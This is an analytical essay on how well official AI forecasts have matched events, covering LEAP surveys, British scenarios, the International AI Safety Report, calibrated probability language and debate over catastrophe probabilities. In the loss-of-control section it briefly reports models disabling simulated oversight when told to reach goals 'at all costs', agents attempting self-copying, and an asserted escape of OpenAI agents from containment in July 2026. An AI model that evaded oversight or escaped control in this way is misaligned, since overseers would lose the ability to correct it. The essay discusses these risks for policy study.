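The programming forecast proved wrong sooner. In a LEAP survey run between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

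However, this test had only 15 problems. According to a note below the institute's post, the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five, only two of which none of those models had solved. With so few problems, a score of 33% is compatible with a true success rate of about 15% to 58%. The experts clearly underestimated the next model, but the result is much weaker evidence that AI progress as a whole was four years ahead of their expectations.

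LEAP's members have since raised their expectations. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, they rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters, whose AI forecasts in the 2022 tournament had been less accurate than the experts', raised their average by about twice as much.

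### The British scenarios of 2023

The first British scenarios had no probabilities, so nobody can score them. The Government Office for Science prepared them quickly for the November 2023 summit and warned that some aspects might soon become dated. The office's 2026 revision shows which aspects became dated.

The "AI Disappoints" scenario has matched events least well so far. In it, capabilities improve more slowly than many expected and investors look for the next big development. By 2026, the largest technology firms had more than doubled their capital spending since 2023, and ChatGPT had grown from roughly 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to around 800 million in late 2025. The Government Office for Science replaced the scenario with "Slow Burn" because it considered AI "unlikely to conclusively disappoint". However, the old scenario describes 2030, so investors could still turn away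 from AI before then.

Other parts held up better. In two of the five original scenarios, access to AI had the highest possible score, partly because of powerful open-source models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model trained at a fraction of its Western competitors' cost, and China has since become the leader in models that anyone can download. The office also wrote that a few large companies were likely to dominate frontier AI over the next few years. This was an actual forecast, though stated in words rather than numbers, and it has been correct so far.

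The scores in the two sets are not comparable. The successor to "AI Wild West" has a capability score of 1 instead of 3, although AI has advanced rapidly since 2023. The office lowered the score because the new scenario represents a slowdown, and the lowest score now represents systems well beyond those of 2026. Readers who compared only the numbers would think the office had become less optimistic about the technology.

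### Adoption, jobs and biology

Almost all the underestimates concern tests that a computer can score. Forecasts about how people will use AI take longer to resolve, and some may turn out to have overestimated the pace of change.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the median expert expects self-driving vehicles to make up 7.3% of ride-hailing in 2027. The superforecaster expects 2.2%, because he assumes their share will roughly double each year, reaching 17.3% in 2030. If he is right about the growth rate, the experts' median forecast for 2027 is more than three times too high.

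For office work, the median LEAP forecast reported by Murphy and colleagues is that AI will assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, up from 4.1% in November 2024. That requires growth of just under 30% a year, far slower than the growth in AI's test scores, which suggests that the experts already expected use to lag behind capability.

The clearest example of an official claim that later seemed to overstate AI progress was a statement about the present, not a forecast. The *International AI Safety Report* stated in 2025 that studies show AI makes software developers more productive, with gains of between 8% and 56%. The second edition, published a year later, also cited a study in which AI slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex tasks, although they believed it had made them faster. Other studies in that edition still found that developers completed some tasks 20–30% faster with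 AI, so the evidence became mixed rather than negative.

The first British set of scenarios included one in which automation starts to disrupt the workforce. By June 2026, hiring had slowed more sharply for entry-level jobs and for jobs more exposed to AI, but the Government Office for Science found little robust evidence that AI was the cause. A LEAP forecast will test part of this. People with no more than a year's experience make up 7% of new hires at 15 leading technology companies, down from 15% in 2023, and the median expert expects the share to stay near 7% until 2040. Even if the forecast is right, it will not show what caused the decline, because some panelists blamed the wider economy.

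In biology, the one available comparison again points to faster progress than expected. In a July 2025 summary of its study with 46 biosecurity experts and 22 forecasters, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) wrote that AI had crossed a critical threshold early that year, while most experts had not expected this until 2030. The participants also thought that recent AI capabilities could raise the risk of a human-caused epidemic two- to fivefold, an estimate that no outcome can yet confirm or refute. Crossing the threshold early is evidence of what AI can do, but it is only weak evidence of how many people will try to misuse it or succeed.

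The forecast that AI might make six years of progress in two is also still unresolved. According to METR (2025), it comes from only 8 experts, whose median was 20%, and 10 superforecasters, whose median was 8%. In groups this small, one or two different members could have moved the medians considerably. There is also no agreed measure of six years of AI progress, so judges may disagree about the outcome even after the date has passed.

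### The cost of publication delay

Every official number about AI is out of date by the time someone reads it. If a quantity doubles every *T* months and someone reads the figure *d* months after the measurement, the current value is 2^(*d*/*T*) times the published one.

| Delay | Growth if doubling takes 7 months | Growth if doubling takes 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3x | 1.7x |
| 6 months | 1.8x | 2.8x |
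| 12 months | 3.3x | 8x |
| 15 months | 4.4x | 13x |
| 24 months | 11x | 64x |

The Safety Report appeared two months after its evidence cut-off, which is quick for a document with more than 100 contributors. But its half-hour figure for software tasks reflects models from the second half of 2025, and officials will use the report until the next edition comes out. A reader who took half an hour as the current level in August 2026 was about a year behind. If the figure doubled every four months, it would have reached four hours by then.

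A reader who mistakes a year-old figure for today's will expect every later milestone one year too late, whatever the doubling time. But a shorter doubling time leaves less warning. Going from half an hour to eight hours takes four doublings, or 28 months if each takes seven months and 16 if each takes four. After a year's delay, a government has 16 months left to prepare in the first case and four in the second.

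Even quickly published projections can be out of date when they appear. The best measured horizon doubled during the three weeks that LEAP's spring survey was open. The new British scenarios, published in June 2026, used METR's February figure of 12 hours at a 50% success rate, although in May METR had added a model with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

A report can print the measurement date and assumed doubling time next to each figure, so that readers can update figures that have gone out of date. The Government Office for Science's scenarios instead describe outcomes in 2030, such as which cognitive tasks people still do better than AI, without tracking individual models. These descriptions stay usable for longer, but they don't help a department work out how far AI has already progressed towards those outcomes.

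## Where reports decline to project, and whether they should

Readers can check official statements about computing power, test scores and task length against outcomes because those statements include a number and a date. On several questions that matter more to governments, official assessments give neither. The reasons usually given are that the data are missing, that experts disagree, or that the question is outside the assessment's mandate.

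The Safety Report's mandate gives no reason to leave out probabilities. Bengio and colleagues write in the executive summary that governments started the series so that institutions could respond to risks "in proportion to their severity and likelihood", which officials can't do without at least a rough idea of the likelihood.

### What the reports leave open

The table shows how the Safety Report and the UN panel's report word their refusals, and the ground each gives.

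| Question | Bengio and colleagues | Ground | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI after 2030 | "even harder to forecast" | Missing data, expert disagreement | "Medium-term" and "long-term" stages without dates | None |
| Date of a specific capability | "researchers cannot reliably predict" it | Missing data | Agents will "soon" complete tasks of days or weeks | None |
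| Probability of loss of control | "unusually ambiguous" | Expert disagreement, missing data | The risk "grows significantly" as agents gain autonomy | None |
| Probability of mass-casualty misuse | "substantial uncertainty remains" | Missing data, partly for legal reasons | "poorly understood" | Missing data, and mandate for military uses |
| Net job losses | "Economists disagree" | Expert disagreement | Research "does not allow a clear conclusion" | Missing data |

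Bengio and colleagues explain why they say little about the years after 2030. Data, chips, capital and energy may become harder to obtain, researchers may find ways around the shortages, and nobody knows which will matter more. Forecasting panels do give dates well beyond 2030, but nobody can check them against outcomes for decades, so a government loses little reliable evidence when a report declines to project that far.

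The UN panel does describe the more distant future, as possible trajectories. For the short term, it lists larger models and early agents that handle real-world tasks. For the medium term, it lists networks of agents, AI combined with robotics, mature tools for inspecting models and established governance frameworks. For the long term, it lists self-improving agents and "exponential acceleration of the technology".

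Without dates, readers can't tell which stage the world has reached. The panel puts orchestrated networks of agents in the medium term, but elsewhere in its report it says that agents already "increasingly orchestrate other AI agents". The order of the stages is also a forecast, since the panel has governance frameworks in place before AI improves itself. It gives no evidence for this order, and it reports that AI developers already use AI to generate 75% of their new code.

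Although the Safety Report declines to date specific capabilities, it does give dates for mathematics scores and software tasks. It gives none for the capabilities that matter most for loss of control, such as sustained autonomous operation. In its section on that risk, the report states that agents still lack this capability and that the length of task they can handle has doubled every seven months, but it does not extend the trend. The section on capabilities by 2030 uses the same doubling time to project tasks lasting several days, but readers have to connect the two passages themselves.

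Loss of control, in the Safety Report's definition, means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for it:

- the systems have the capabilities to undermine human control
- they have a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully
- people deploy them where they have the opportunity to do so

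Experts disagree about all three, and the evidence is limited. In laboratory tests, for example, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight mechanisms. But models could not reliably complete some of the steps needed to copy themselves, such as passing identity checks to rent cloud computers.

Bengio and colleagues list "uncertainty estimation" among the evidence gaps for this risk. They could have filled some of this gap themselves, since they had already developed capability forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute. They are more definite about current systems, which they write "lack the capabilities to pose such risks". That is close to giving the systems of late 2025 a zero probability of posing the risk. Officials should not apply that estimate to later systems, such as the OpenAI agents that escaped their containment in July 2026.

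Evidence on biological weapons is missing partly because collecting it can be illegal or dangerous. A study of whether AI helps people make a weapon could violate the Biological Weapons Convention or national security laws, so researchers often test harmless substitute tasks, such as culturing low-risk bacteria. Governments also classify much of the relevant data. Of the few published studies, earlier ones found little or no benefit over using the internet alone, but they used small samples and older models. A more recent one found that AI systems without safeguards gave substantial help.

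The UN panel also cites its mandate. The General Assembly restricted it to non-military matters, so the panel leaves out chemical and biological misuse in the military domain. This reason is clear and honest, but governments must look elsewhere for an assessment of state weapons programmes.

AI companies have had to decide on safeguards without a probability of harm. In 2025 several added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. This is reasonable for a low-cost safeguard such as an input filter, because the threshold *C*/*L* is tiny when the possible loss is an epidemic. The same reasoning would be a much weaker argument for an expensive measure, such as withdrawing a model.

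The refusal to project AI's overall effect on jobs is the hardest to justify. Bengio and colleagues forecast that AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks", but they don't forecast the net effect on jobs, which also depends on how much new work appears. They say economists disagree partly because they make different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people.

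The UN panel cites a large forecasting exercise with economists, AI researchers and superforecasters that produced a different finding. Most of the disagreement among experts remained when they assumed the same pace of AI progress. They disagreed mainly about how labour markets would absorb AI. Both accounts may be right, because the exercise looked ahead to 2030 and the Safety Report's "eventually" sets no date. But if the panel is right about the next few years, uncertainty about AI capabilities is a weak reason not to forecast employment in 2030.

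The same exercise shows that such forecasts are possible. Its median forecast was that US total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) would be growing 1.2% a year by 2030. The panel describes this figure in its main text as AI's contribution to productivity, but in a footnote as total productivity growth, which would include gains unrelated to AI. The panel gives no similar forecast for employment.

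### Words with and without numbers

In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked his colleagues, who had all agreed to that wording, what odds they had meant by it. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Calibrated language is meant to prevent this by giving each term a fixed range of probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses one such scale, and British intelligence analysts use another, the Probability Yardstick.

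| IPCC term | Probability | British intelligence term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95% or more |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
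| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Remote chance | 5% or less |

The same word can mean different things on the two scales. On the IPCC's scale, an event with a 3% chance is "unlikely", although a more exact term is available. A British analyst would not use that word for it. A report on AI would therefore have to state which scale it uses.

The AI reports mostly express probability in words with no numerical range. "Could" is correct whether the probability is 1% or 99%, and "plausible" rules out little more. Bengio and colleagues sometimes use both, as in "plausible that progress could slow or plateau". They also use "likely", but neither their introduction nor their description of the report's process defines a range for it. "Experts disagree" describes only the experts, and it is equally true whether they are split between 1% and 2% or between 1% and 90%.

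One sentence from the Safety Report shows what calibration would change. Bengio and colleagues write that if capabilities continue to improve at their current rate, AI systems will by 2030 complete well-scoped software tasks that take engineers multiple days. Taking "multiple days" as two working days, a calibrated version could be:

> By the end of 2030, AI systems will likely (66–100%) complete well-scoped software tasks of 16 hours with an 80% success rate (medium confidence).

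This version has no "if", so the authors would be vouching for the trend itself. Going from half an hour at the end of 2025 to 16 hours takes five doublings in five years, so "likely" would mean at least a two-in-three chance that the doubling time averages 12 months or less.

The calibrated sentence would also commit Bengio and colleagues to a view on the OECD's scenarios. Under the OECD's rule for slower progress, each doubling takes 30% longer than the last, so the task horizon would reach only about 14 hours by the end of 2030. The calibrated sentence would therefore imply a probability of roughly two thirds or more for the two faster scenarios combined. Bengio and colleagues avoid this judgement when they write that there is "little expert consensus on which trajectory is most likely".

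In return, readers could follow how the evidence changes. By May 2026 the measured horizon was about three hours. From there, it would reach 16 hours by the end of 2030 even if the doubling time rose to 23 months, which would have been a good reason to raise "likely" to "very likely" in the next update.

Writers who adopt calibrated language still have to decide whether to give a probability for loss of control. The IPCC rates its confidence in a finding by how good the evidence is and how far experts agree, and normally adds a separate likelihood only when confidence is high. By that standard, it would probably describe the finding on loss of control as "limited evidence, low agreement" and give no probability. British intelligence analysts can give a probability and add that their confidence in it is low. An AI report could defensibly follow either practice, and readers would learn more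 from either than from "varies greatly".

Readers can also misunderstand fixed probability terms. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that many readers took the IPCC's "very likely" to mean much less than 90%, even when the definitions were available. Printing the range next to the word reduced the problem, so a report that adopts such terms should include the range each time it uses one.

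### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for refusal

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the numbers themselves. They accept that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late to act on. But governments must set priorities, and they spend little on the threat of an alien invasion, so the bare possibility of a catastrophe is not enough. Their argument can be set out in five steps:

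1. Governments should base policy on a probability only if its authors can justify it to people who do not already share their view.
2. Forecasters can justify a probability with a reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases. Insurers have millions of car journeys to count, but there has never been an AI catastrophe on this scale.
3. They can also use a tested theory. Astronomers calculate the risk of an asteroid impact from physics and observation, but no comparable theory predicts how future AI systems and the people who use them will behave.
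4. Failing both, forecasters can point to a record of skill on similar questions. Nobody has such a record for events that are unique, very rare or decades away.
5. The published probabilities are therefore personal opinions, and putting them in numbers makes them look like measurements.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that such probabilities should not inform policy.

They are right about the reference class. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule of thumb, gives an event that has not happened in *n* trials a probability of 1/(*n* + 2) on the next one. If each of the three years from ChatGPT's release to the end of 2025 counts as a trial without an AI catastrophe, the chance for the following year is 20%. If the trials are the 80 years since 1945, roughly the age of electronic computers, it is 1.2%. The choice of starting date changes the answer by a factor of 16, and the data provide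 no basis for choosing the right date.

The Safety Report's three conditions for loss of control provide a structure but not a tested theory. Suppose an expert can say only that each condition has between a 10% and 50% chance of holding, given that the previous ones hold. The chance that all three hold is then anywhere from 0.1% to 12.5%. This range includes both the 3% chance of human extinction from AI that specialists gave in the 2022 tournament and the 0.4% that superforecasters gave, so it can't help decide between them.

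The point about skill also holds for rare events. If a forecaster gives 100 independent disasters a 1% chance each and none happens, this hardly counts against the forecaster, because the forecasts imply a 37% chance of that result (0.99^100). About 300 such questions would have to pass without a disaster before the result became surprising at the usual 5% level.

Kapoor was in the writing group for the 2026 Safety Report, and Narayanan was a Senior Adviser. The report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent any contributor's views, and the published text does not show who decided to leave out probabilities of catastrophe. The report mostly fits Kapoor and Narayanan's position, since it gives numbers for near-term capabilities but none for catastrophes. An exception is the 8% and 20% figures for a threefold acceleration of AI progress, which, like catastrophe, has no good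 reference class.

### Replies to the argument

One reply is that governments rely on an implicit probability even when a report gives none, because a ministry that decides against a precaution is treating the risk as small. If forecasting is too unreliable for anyone to justify a 5% estimate of the chance of catastrophe, nobody can justify a 0.01% estimate either, so this unreliability is no more a reason to do nothing than to impose strict controls.

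Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help across a range of risk estimates, including a negligible one. Better protection of hospitals and power grids against cyberattacks, for example, is useful even if advanced AI never causes a disaster. This advice is sound, but governments must also decide whether to take precautions that are worthwhile only if the risk is substantial, such as restricting the most capable models, and the advice does not help them do that.

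A product manager at Metaculus gives another reply in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*. She argues that probabilities complement scenarios and make people accountable, because others can track who predicts AI progress accurately. Such tracking works for questions that resolve within a few years, but it helps much less with catastrophes, because forecasters with good records in the 2022 tournament did not tend to give either higher or lower estimates of the risk.

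Short-range questions can still cover the steps that would lead to a catastrophe. For example, forecasters could estimate the probability that by the end of 2027 an AI agent will copy itself to outside servers without permission, or that a new study will find that AI helps novices with harmless laboratory work. When the Safety Report appeared, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium, had funded such a study but had not reported the results. A forecast of the results could have been scored as soon as they came out.

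Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also covers only some of the refusals, because it concerns events that are rare, unique or far in the future. Employment is different, since statistical offices publish figures every month and economists have decades of forecasts to learn from. A report could give a range for the US employment rate in 2030 and compare it with a forecast that assumes no further progress in AI. Forecasts of many specific capabilities can also be checked within a few years if the report names a test. The argument therefore supports leaving out a probability of extinction, but not leaving out forecasts for jobs and near-term capabilities.

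### What should count as evidence

When a report declines to give a probability, governments still have to decide what to do in the meantime. Two groups of researchers argued in 2025 that policymakers who wait for observed harm define evidence too narrowly.

Governor Gavin Newsom of California commissioned the California Report on Frontier AI Policy after vetoing an AI safety bill in 2024. A group led by the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Tour Chayes and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar published it in June 2025. It recommends that policymakers consider simulations, modelling, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as well as past harms. For example, it says nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause enormous damage. It also cites tobacco companies, which knew about the harms of their product long before they admitted them.

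*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, goes further and argues that a very high standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks systematically. This is because companies choose what to disclose, and new or diffuse harms leave less evidence than familiar ones. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries also used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. Casper and his co-authors therefore want governments to begin with rules that produce evidence, such as model registration, independent risk assessments and incident reporting.

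The official reports support part of this case. Bengio and colleagues write that developers withhold much of their information about training data and risk assessments, and that leading companies have internal systems more capable than their public ones. According to the UN panel, government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Some of the "missing data" behind the reports' refusals to project therefore already exist, and a government could require companies to hand them over.

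There are good objections to the historical examples, though. The warnings about tobacco and fossil fuels proved right, and a fair comparison would include warnings that proved wrong, such as the biologist Paul Ehrlich's 1968 prediction that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Tobacco regulators could also draw on large studies of smokers, and physicists had a tested theory of nuclear explosions. Narayanan and Kapoor find these kinds of justification missing for AI catastrophes.

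The nuclear example also concerns what a weapon can do, which does not show how likely anyone is to use it. Laboratory tests of AI have the same limit. A test in which a model troubleshoots a virology protocol is good evidence of a capability, but it does not show how many people would try to misuse the model or whether they could obtain the materials. Report writers who consider a wider range of evidence must still judge how much each item should count.

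A company may ask for more evidence because it wants to delay regulation, but the existing evidence may still be weak. Officials have to assess whether it is, regardless of the company's motives, and they can do that better if they have the company's data.

The two sides disagree less about policy than about the probability of catastrophe. Rules that produce evidence usually impose a small burden compared with restrictions on AI development, and they are useful even if the risk of catastrophe turns out to be negligible, so they also meet Narayanan and Kapoor's test. Small developers may struggle with the paperwork, and regulators may collect reports that nobody has time to read, but a government can weigh these ordinary regulatory problems without knowing how likely a catastrophe is.

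The Safety Report's writing group included people from both sides of this debate: Kapoor, Casper, and two of the California report's authors, Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer. Both sides could accept a report that declines to project if it specified which data are missing, who holds them and which result would allow an estimate. Bengio and colleagues come close to this for biological risk. They explain the legal obstacles, write that larger studies are needed and name one that is under way. They could also have stated what effect in that study would lead them to call the risk to the public substantial, so that governments could prepare a response before the results arrived.
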